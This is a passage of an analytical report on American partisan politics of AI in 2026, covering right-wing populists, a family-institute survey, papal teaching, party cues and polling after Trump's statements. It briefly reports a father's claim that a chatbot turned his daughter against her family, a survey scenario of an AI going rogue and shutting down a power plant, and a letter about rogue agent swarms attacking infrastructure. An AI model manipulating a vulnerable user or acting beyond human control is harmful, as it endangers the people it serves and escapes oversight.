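This approach also has a drawback that Sacks should recognize. When officials decide case by case and without clear public rules which models may go on sale, a company can't know in advance what will satisfy them. Large companies with friends in the White House can handle that uncertainty much better than start-ups can.

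On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a description of it as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. Trump also made "super intelligence" the executive branch's official name for AI, a week after telling the United Nations that American documents would use it (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). In a YouGov poll that week, only 9% of people preferred "super intelligence", while 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). A pact that is only morally binding carries no legal penalty, so its force depends on how much the companies care about their reputations and on what Trump does to one that breaks it.

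## The right that distrusts AI companies

Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley think AI is powerful, as Donald Trump does, but they expect a few rich companies to use that power against ordinary Americans. Their part of the right includes two groups that think nobody holds AI companies accountable: populists, who care most about workers and resent elites, and religious conservatives, who care most about children, marriage and human dignity.

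### Work, family and accountability

Hawley said in September 2025 that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helps install "a rich and powerful elite". The word "worth" extends his argument beyond wages. If a job gives people a respected place in their community, a government check can't fully replace it, even one that matches their old pay.

The argument about childhood is mainly about "companions", chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies (Toscano and Stone, 2026), describes a companion app, rated for ages four and up, that features a cartoon girl in a bikini. A father told Toscano and Stone that ChatGPT had "brainwashed" his teenage daughter into hating her family. One family's account can't show how common such cases are, but the harm it describes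 doesn't require superintelligence, only a chatbot good enough to hold a lonely child's attention.

In earlier polls, the institute asked about two remedies. One would let families sue when an AI product harms a child. The other, a "duty of loyalty", would require chatbots to serve their users' best interests, much as a lawyer must serve a client's. Under that duty, a company that profits from long conversations might have to end some of them.

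### Bannon, Hawley, DeSantis and Blackburn

The day after Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, Bannon demanded tougher restrictions at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on September 15, 2026. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Shepard and Birnbaum reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (2026) that he warned of potentially catastrophic risks and of a "bottomless pit abyss of the downside". The next morning, Inskeep interviewed him for NPR about why he wanted to rein in the technology, in *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed* (2026).

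Bannon expects legislation to be "enormously complicated", so he would rather have Trump act by executive order than wait for Congress. But this plan depends on Trump, who had just written that AI needs no guardrail except himself.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. The day after Trump's posts, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they had sent congressional leaders a letter asking for a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Hawley's 2025 complaint was about who gains from AI. In the letter, he also makes a claim about what AI can already do without anyone's permission, which is much closer to Bernie Sanders's fear of losing control.

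Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has focused on local power. He introduced a bill that would let communities veto data centers, according to City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank that dislikes the idea. A town doesn't need a view on how capable AI is to use such a veto. It could reject a data center because it expects AI to fail and leave an empty building behind, or because it expects AI to succeed and take people's jobs.

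Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee is harder to classify. In July 2025 she sponsored the amendment that removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. She later released a large federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full name includes a pledge to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She evidently objects less to national rules than to removing state protections before anything replaces them. DeSantis's bill and Blackburn's proposal both predate Trump's hoax posts by months, so neither shows whether its sponsor was willing to contradict him on AI risk.

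A second quarrel with Trump followed Nvidia's announcement on November 23 that Jensen Huang would return as chief executive. Trump had intervened with the company's board. Huang had stepped down after reports of an affair with a woman whom U.S. authorities accuse of spying for China, though the attorney general implied there was no evidence that Huang had broken the law. According to Scribner (2026), in *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker*, Bannon questioned whether Trump was in effect nationalizing Nvidia, and the activist Laura Loomer warned of damage to national security. Several Republican senators called for tough oversight.

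The episode suggests that Republicans became more willing to challenge Trump after the midterms. It is weak evidence about whether they fear AI, because the critics objected to corruption and to the possibility that advanced chips had reached China, and someone who thinks AI is safe could object to both.

### The Institute for Family Studies survey

Toscano and Stone's report, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure how far Trump's voters share this distrust. The institute surveyed almost 6,200 registered voters, using a national sample and larger samples in five states it calls red (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and one it calls purple (Michigan).

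The institute has a stake in the results. It campaigns against preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI, and Toscano directs its Family First Technology Initiative. He and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and cite as evidence that several respondents complained of a bias in favor of AI. This evidence is weak, because people who hate AI may well see bias in a neutral question, and the institute didn't formally code the comments.

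Respondents first chose the description closest to their own view of AI. Thirty-six percent chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting", so 71% gave a negative answer. In Pew's June 2025 poll, only about half of each party was more concerned than excited. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, but the institute's question has no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side. Opinions of AI may also have worsened in the seven months between the polls.

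The institute then showed people five statements by public figures, in random order and without names. Leaving out the names kept respondents from simply following a politician they liked. But the statements are of very different kinds.

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Kind of statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must use moral judgment | Value | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI hurts workers and empowers an elite | Risk claim | 44% |
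| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | Forecast | 38% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | Policy preference | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be our best invention, and building it is a duty | Value | 32% |

An AI executive could agree with the pope's statement, so the fact that it ranked first doesn't show that voters side with the industry's critics. The comparison between Hawley and Sacks is more informative because both took a side. Hawley did better than Sacks but didn't reach a majority.

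About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Sixty-two percent said states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, though the word "free" may have raised support. A pollster who asked whether companies should follow one national rule or fifty different ones might get a majority for preemption.

The survey also asked when a company should face major fines. Seventy percent said it should if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support in both cases tended to be higher in the red states than nationally. Voters there seem to take loss of control seriously enough to want companies fined for it, though they may not expect it to happen.

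The report describes strong support for regulation in a group that combines Trump voters with conservatives who didn't vote in 2024, but its text gives few exact figures for this group. Neutral polls also find majorities for regulation, but smaller ones. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That question is broader, and people are most willing to punish harm to children.

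Toscano and Stone ran an experiment to find out whether any of this affects votes. Each respondent read about one candidate, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits to power data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone assigned the descriptions at random, so differences in responses between the positions reflect the positions rather than differences among the readers.

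Trump voters rewarded Republicans who supported liability. Nationally, they were close to neutral on the other two positions. When Toscano and Stone grouped states by Trump's 2024 vote share, Republican-leaning voters in the reddest states opposed Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in the bluest states favored them. The support in the bluest states contradicts the report's own claim that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners".

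These finer results are also much less certain. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, or about 172 respondents each if they were equal in size. Suppose that in one combination 30% say "more likely" and 30% say "less likely". The margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.6/172) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points, before any weighting. With 36 results to choose from, one or two could easily look important by luck. And people who say that one issue would change their vote have not yet weighed it against immigration, prices and the rest of the ballot.

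The survey supports the populists' argument about work more than the religious one. Among parents, 38% worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, 33% about society's morals, and 26% about passing on religious practice. More parents worried about children's health (51%) or crime (50%).

### The religious argument

Pope Leo XIV has made the best-known religious case for limits on AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, issued in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI (Newsweek, 2026, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*). An encyclical is a formal teaching letter and one of the most important documents a pope issues.

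On October 30 the pope told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, 2026, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

This argument is about what AI is as much as what it can do. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which patients get a scarce treatment, and a patient it turned away dies. If the system is a tool, the hospital made the decision and must defend it, but if the law treats the system as a person, the hospital can blame it, though it can't feel shame or go to prison. Making the system more accurate would save lives but wouldn't change who ought to answer for its mistakes.

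Like the pope, Emily Bender denies that AI is a person, but his argument doesn't require AI to be weak. A Catholic could believe that AI will soon outperform every doctor and still object to calling it a person.

Legal personhood needn't let anyone escape responsibility, since corporations are already legal persons and courts can still punish the executives who run them. But corporate law also protects shareholders from most of a company's debts, which is the kind of gap in responsibility the pope fears. His argument leaves open whether an AI system could ever have experiences of its own. If one did, denying it any protection might be wrong, even if doing so kept human responsibility clear.

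The pope's position isn't partisan. A Republican legislator could use it to keep AI from owning property, and a Democrat could use it to require human approval for every air strike. The pope also said that many ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions to apply them, especially international ones. Sanders wants something similar, but Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

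### Sharing a stage with Sanders

Sanders spoke just before Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly. The Future of Life Institute organized the event around 33 principles it had issued in March, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The principles require, among other things, that humans remain in charge of AI. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie". He and Bannon agreed that AI companies have too much power and are moving too fast, and that the result could be catastrophic.

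*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026), however, describes their proposals as "far apart". They differ most on China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to first "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, with "no chips" and no stolen technology for China, and then regulate the industry at home.

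Bannon's order makes some sense, because if cutting off chips slowed China, the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. But a cutoff would also give China a reason to refuse a treaty, and China would keep building AI with its own chips. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, it would be about as dangerous built in China as in the United States.

Not everyone on the right who distrusts AI companies agrees with Bannon about this. In a September 2 article in the conservative Washington Examiner, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

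So far, cooperation has produced more joint events than laws. Reports on the Sanders–Casar bill name no Republican sponsor. The clearest joint effort involving a right-wing populist is Hawley's bill with Blumenthal, which would require testing of what AI systems can do. Unlike the ban, it is not based on the assumption that the most advanced systems must be stopped. Even people who think the danger is exaggerated could support a testing program, since the results might support their view.

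Solender lists other bipartisan bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require a "kill switch" that lets a person shut down an AI system. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, have a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Obernolte is not a populist, and Toscano and Stone describe him as close to the industry. His involvement shows that Republicans can support AI rules without sharing Bannon's hostility to the companies.

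Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party's populists can pass one alone. In September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the ban will both lapse in early January unless Congress passes them. Lieu has privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats control the House in 2027.

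## How party leaders and campaigns shape belief

Few voters have tested an AI agent or read a bill on superintelligence, so many rely on politicians they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or outlet about what people like them think. Such cues can explain how people with similar jobs and experience of chatbots come to disagree about AI. In September 2026, President Trump gave Republicans an unusually clear cue. Polls suggest that it changed some Republicans' views on how fast AI should develop, but most still disagreed with him.

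### How a cue works

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Applied to Trump's post calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, it works like this:

1. Trump publishes the post, and news outlets repeat it.
2. Some people hear about it. Those who follow politics closely are the most likely to.
3. Each of them accepts or rejects the message. People tend to reject a message that conflicts with their political loyalties, but only if they notice the conflict, and the speaker's party is the easiest way to notice.
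4. An accepted message joins whatever else the person has heard about AI, including messages that point the other way.
5. When a pollster calls, the person answers from whichever of these thoughts come to mind, and recent ones come most easily.

A message affects fewer people at each step. Suppose 60% of Republicans hear about the post, half of those accept it, and a third of those who accept it change their survey answers. The party's result then moves by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The poll can change even if few people have reconsidered the question, because the last step requires only a different survey answer.

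Zaller's account predicts that attentive voters in both parties move in the same direction when party leaders agree, and that the most attentive Democrats and Republicans move furthest apart when leaders split. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals supported the war while leaders agreed on it, then turned against it after leaders divided.

Agreement between voters and their party doesn't prove that the party shaped the voters' views. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and of the Democrats were more likely than others to favor four kinds of moderation of AI systems. The study attributes this to party cues because the parties' leaders take the same view. But people who already liked regulation may have chosen those parties for that reason.

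In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters adopt their preferred candidate's positions or choose candidates who already share their own. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Few changed candidates to match their views on the policy. Lenz also found that voters do judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

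Party cues can probably shift opinion more on some AI questions than on others. People can see their own electric bills, but they have to rely on someone else's judgment about whether a future system would escape human control.

### How an issue acquires a party side

Voters can't receive opposing cues until leaders disagree. Jacobson and colleagues studied how that happens, using a survey of state legislators and four cases of AI regulation that became law between 2019 and 2022. They identify four triggers of partisanship:

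- **How politicians define the problem.** Legislators from both parties objected to secret algorithms and to invasions of privacy. They split when the debate turned to racial bias.
- **Which policy tool they choose.** In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
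- **Who takes part.** In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations lined up against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups over AI in insurance pricing, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and that bill won some Republican votes.
- **Which existing issue they attach it to.** A bill about policing or insurance inherits old quarrels. The Colorado facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it out of the usual fight over crime.

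All four appeared in Idaho in 2019, when the legislature debated a bill on software that courts use to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies first argued that the software could be racially biased. Another legislator denied that it was. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers called the danger theoretical and said that the real injustice was the existing bail system, which favors people with money.

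The bill's supporters then made it mainly about secrecy. Chaney said there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". An amendment dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept the requirement to open it to public inspection. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, which broadened the subject from crime to government software in general. After barely getting out of committee, the bill passed unanimously.

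The other important participant was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group that helped draft the bill. Its members insure bail bonds and lose business when courts release people without bail. Part of this bipartisan agreement therefore came from an industry protecting itself from a competitor. The unanimity is also less impressive because Republicans dominated the legislature.

Because the problem, the tool and the attached issue all changed together in Idaho, the case can't show which mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so a trigger strong enough to kill a bill would be missing from their evidence.

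Their survey has a worse problem. They emailed 7,355 legislators and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Legislators who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Republicans made up 65% of the sample and 54% of all legislators. That leaves about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and with groups that small, chance alone could produce a gap of

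1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points. When 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, the parties may have agreed, or they may have differed by quite a lot. The survey is more convincing where the gaps are huge. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and on autonomous weapons the shares were 65% and 29%.

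Local officials were similarly split over policy tools. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republicans supported stronger antitrust rules and a robot tax less than Democrats did. The gap on antitrust didn't measurably change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the arrival of ChatGPT did not by itself drive the parties further apart on it.

The Sanders–Casar ban has several of these triggers. It is a prohibition backed by prison sentences, and its best-known champion is one of the most left-wing senators. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program is less restrictive and has a sponsor from each party. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, Republicans should find the testing program much easier to support, even if they share Sanders's fears.

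### What experiments add

To measure the effect of a cue, an experimenter has to separate the speaker from the argument. If everyone who reads a warning about AI also learns that Sanders wrote it, a change in their opinions could be due to the warning or to his name.

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that can separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of its source. Within a representative U.S. survey, they randomly varied both what a media message said and who delivered it. The messages concerned racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. They then measured support for regulating AI, partly with questions about attitudes and partly with tasks closer to real behavior. If the same words produce different opinions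 when the source changes, the difference is the effect of the source. Their abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence for how to study cues from sources than for how strong those cues are.

A larger, later experiment does report them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

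| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

These effects are modest, given that 64% of the control group already wanted politicians to intervene. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their policy preferences. But politicians repeat their messages, and a single reading can't show what months of repetition would do. About 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

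The statements mostly shifted the views of people who initially disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. Although this seems to contradict Zaller's expectation that people resist unwelcome messages, resistance depends on recognizing that a message comes from the other side, and readers can't easily tell that when the politician is invented. If the optimistic statement had carried Trump's name, it might have persuaded more Republicans and annoyed Democrats into wanting more regulation. Testing this would require showing people the same claim about AI with a Republican's name, a Democrat's name and no name.

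Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicians had good reason to avoid AI as a topic, because discussing it made people less willing to act and brought their views closer together. Two years later, politicians in both parties talked mostly about AI for much of September.

### September 2026

In that month, an alarming event and a clear cue from a party leader arrived within a week of each other.

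- **September 8:** Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that people view 173 million times by September 25.
- **By September 10:** Two safety researchers still at Anthropic back his account, one of them calling it "broadly accurate". Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, calls the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain calls for an international treaty on superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported.
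- **September 12:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also endorse finding ways to control the pace.
- **September 13 and 14:** Trump rejects the warnings. At around the same time, the White House shares a Pentagon post that calls for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to a charitable movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.
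- **The following two weeks:** Investors, podcasters and political groups attack Coxon, other former employees and the organizations that warn about AI.

For the first few days, Republicans had no party line, and Cruz sounded much like Sanders. Trump then set one that evidently didn't come from his voters, most of whom wanted AI development to slow down.

But even after September 14, Republicans heard conflicting messages from their own side. JD Vance and Mike Johnson talked about risks and guardrails, Josh Hawley pressed for a vote on testing, and Steve Bannon warned of catastrophe. On Zaller's account, a Republican who followed the news closely would have heard both messages, and Trump's would have had less effect than his message on an issue like immigration, where the party mostly agrees.

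### Who was behind the backlash?

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), the most detailed study of the attacks on safety advocates, concludes that people close to the AI industry drove many of them. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that were spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary, and criticizing METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. All nine had circulated before Coxon resigned, but they became much more common afterward.

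Johnston found that many of the loudest accounts belonged to an overlapping network that included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, and three political groups (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future). He also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few people on the left who regard fears about safety as hype.

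Johnston has a stake in this. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. His side benefits if the public sees its critics as paid operatives.

His evidence shows that people with an interest in light regulation took part in the backlash, but it is weaker on how much of the backlash they caused. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the message, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from people linked to the industry. The timing doesn't show coordination either. A resignation viewed 173 million times would set off a burst of posts from critics who had never spoken to each other, and a search for posts praising Coxon would have found the same jump.

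Similar content would be better evidence of coordination than similar timing. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, all attacking a bill to keep advanced chips from China. Proof of coordination would require something like a contract, a payment or a shared script.

The other side makes the same accusation. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately alleged that some safety advocates act in their own interest or that of hidden billionaire backers. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. The funding does exist, and Johnston himself writes that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public. But a grant doesn't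 show that the donor dictated the message, since donors also fund people who already agree with them.

The industry's money goes into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic and the Brockmans have given the two rival networks a total of $65 million. Split evenly among all 435 House districts, that would be about $150,000 each, too little to change many minds about AI. But spending $6.5 million on each of ten primaries could decide some of them and frighten politicians elsewhere. The money is therefore more likely to affect what politicians dare to say about AI than to persuade voters directly, though voters may later take cues from what politicians say.

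Both networks support candidates from both parties, so voters can't tell from their spending which view is the Republican one, but they can tell from the online attacks. Someone who reads that AI safety is "woke" immediately learns which side to take, but not whether the systems are dangerous. The same kind of link to an old quarrel split the legislators in Colorado.

### Did Republicans change their minds?

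Before September, the parties held similar views on AI's general risk, with 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats rating it at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). But there were already signs of a drift. In May, Axios reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, and suggested that Trump's embrace of the technology might be reassuring some of his supporters.

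*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, provides the earliest measure of opinion after Trump's posts. When asked which mattered more to them in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% chose innovation. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, with 42% unsure and 18% disapproving. Many Republicans also couldn't follow his lead because they didn't know where he stood. 42% thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure.

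| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, before September | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Risks are very serious | YouGov, September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
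| Developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The gaps are much larger in the last two rows. One explanation is that the message took a week to spread. Another is that Trump had clearly rejected a slowdown and the warnings of catastrophe, but had never told anyone to prefer innovation to safety, so Republicans who wanted to agree with him could copy his position only on the first two subjects.

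The best available comparison is on speed. Between the YouGov and AP-NORC polls, the share of Republicans saying "too fast" fell by 12 points, while the share of Democrats saying so rose by 5. This 17-point relative shift is too large to blame on chance, though the pollsters' different wording may explain some of it.

Trump may have caused part of that movement without persuading any Republicans. When he calls a danger a hoax, Democrats who distrust him have a reason to take it more seriously.

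Republicans' concern that AI could end humanity may not have changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023 and 44% were in 2026, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%. The gap on this question opened because liberals became more worried. However, conservatives and Republicans aren't quite the same people, and two polls three years apart could miss a rise followed by a fall.

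Events can raise concern without prompting from party leaders. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings, and few Britons take their cues from American parties. Coxon's posts and the attack on Hugging Face could have increased worry among Americans of every party while Trump's reply held it down among Republicans. In that case, surveys would show no change among conservatives even though Trump's cue had affected them.

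People also change parties. If worried Republicans had begun to call themselves independents, the remaining Republicans would look calmer even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. This could account for only a small part of the shift in views on speed. For departures alone to lower the share saying "too fast" from 66% to 54%, 26 of every 100 Republicans would have had to stop identifying with the party between June and late September, all of them from the worried group.

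Whatever effect the cue had on Republicans, it didn't persuade the wider public. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which most voters wanted new regulations.

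Democrats may have gained from this, but poll results differ. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on September 29, Democrats led 42% to 29% on which party would handle AI better, while AP-NORC found almost no difference between the parties the same week. Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred a Democratic House by 12 points, so the 13-point lead on AI may only reflect a general preference for Democrats.

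Separating persuasion from these other causes would take interviews with the same people before and after, the kind of evidence Lenz used. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is well placed to provide this, because it questioned mostly the same people in the winter and summer of 2026, including more than 500 Republicans each time. If it asks them again, it can check whether the Republicans who became less worried were the ones who had heard Trump's message, and whether those who had approved of him most changed the most.

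## Jobs, interests and local costs

Democrats and Republicans may also disagree about AI because it affects them differently. People have reason to welcome a technology that benefits them and to resist one that harms them, whatever their party's leaders say. This explanation accounts well for who uses AI at work and for the votes against data centers, but much less well for how quickly the parties' views have changed since 2023.

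### Who uses AI at work

In early 2026, 30.1% of Democratic workers and 25% of Republican workers used AI in their jobs daily or a few times a week, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). The figures come from the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys many of the same workers repeatedly.

Bloom and Makridis found that the gap between the parties comes mostly from differences in their supporters' jobs, education or age, so it doesn't show that Democrats like AI more. The gap lost statistical significance once they accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries.

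An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each party has 1,000 workers.

| Kind of job | Democrats | Use AI often | Republicans | Use AI often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 600 | 40% | 300 | 42% |
| Other jobs | 400 | 15% | 700 | 17% |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 24.5% |

Republicans use AI slightly more than Democrats in both office and other jobs. But overall use is 5.5 points higher among Democrats, because twice as many of them work in offices, where people in both parties use AI more.

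Researchers can remove this effect from real data by comparing Democrats with Republicans who have the same education or the same kind of job. Bloom and Makridis do this in the February 2026 version of their paper, using 34,749 survey responses from 2024 and 2025.

| What the comparison holds constant | Democratic lead in frequent use |
|---|---|
| Survey date only | 4.8 points |
| Education | 0.8 points |
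| Occupation | 1.6 points |
| Industry | 2.3 points |
| All of these, plus age, sex, race and family | −2.1 points |

The education result is easy to check by hand. Among Democrats, 57% had a college degree and 23% had some college, compared with 30% and 30% of Republicans. Within either party, graduates were 16.2 points more likely than people with no college to use AI often, and people with some college were 5.3 points more likely. Education alone should therefore produce a gap of

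0.162 × (0.57 − 0.30) + 0.053 × (0.23 − 0.30) ≈ 0.040,

or 4.0 of the 4.8 points, which leaves the 0.8 in the table.

The reversal is less certain than the disappearance. The last comparison leaves out people whose occupation or industry is missing, so its 27,011 responses cover a somewhat different group of workers. Its occupational categories are also broad. If people choose their jobs partly for reasons connected with their politics, holding the job constant also removes some of the influence of politics.

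The workplace itself seems to matter. Democrats were about 9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say their employer had integrated AI tools. Among people who used AI, Republicans were more likely to use it for dealing with customers, and Democrats for generating ideas and pulling information together. One would expect similar differences between sales and research jobs.

None of this shows what people believe about AI, but Gallup asked respondents how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their jobs within five years. Over 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought this at least somewhat likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By early 2026 the gap had grown to 4.2 percentage points. Bloom and Makridis report that differences in the jobs the two parties' supporters hold don't explain the increase, since those jobs can't have changed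 enough in a few months.

### Exposure can mean a raise or a layoff

Researchers call a job "exposed" if AI can do many of its tasks. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 American counties with the most exposed workers voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, even though Trump won the great majority of counties. They measured exposure by how people use Anthropic's Claude, and counted tasks that Claude completes with little human input twice as heavily as tasks on which a person works with it.

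Muro and colleagues attribute the pattern to sorting, since programmers and marketers cluster in big cities that vote Democratic for many other reasons. Their data describe places rather than people, so they can't show whether a Republican accountant in Manhattan, an exposed Democratic county, is more worried than a Democratic coworker.

They expect the most exposed Democratic counties to become centers of anxiety about AI. But exposure could also make people view AI favorably. A programmer who finishes her work in half the time might get a raise, or she and her colleague might lose their jobs. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall notes that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect better earnings and prospects, and argues that exposure should therefore weaken their support for redistribution. In an American poll reported by Semafor, 40% of workers earning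 $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

Democrats hold more of the exposed jobs, which could explain either why they fear AI or why they welcome it. This explains little without evidence on whether these workers expect to gain or lose from AI.

### Four beliefs about winners and losers

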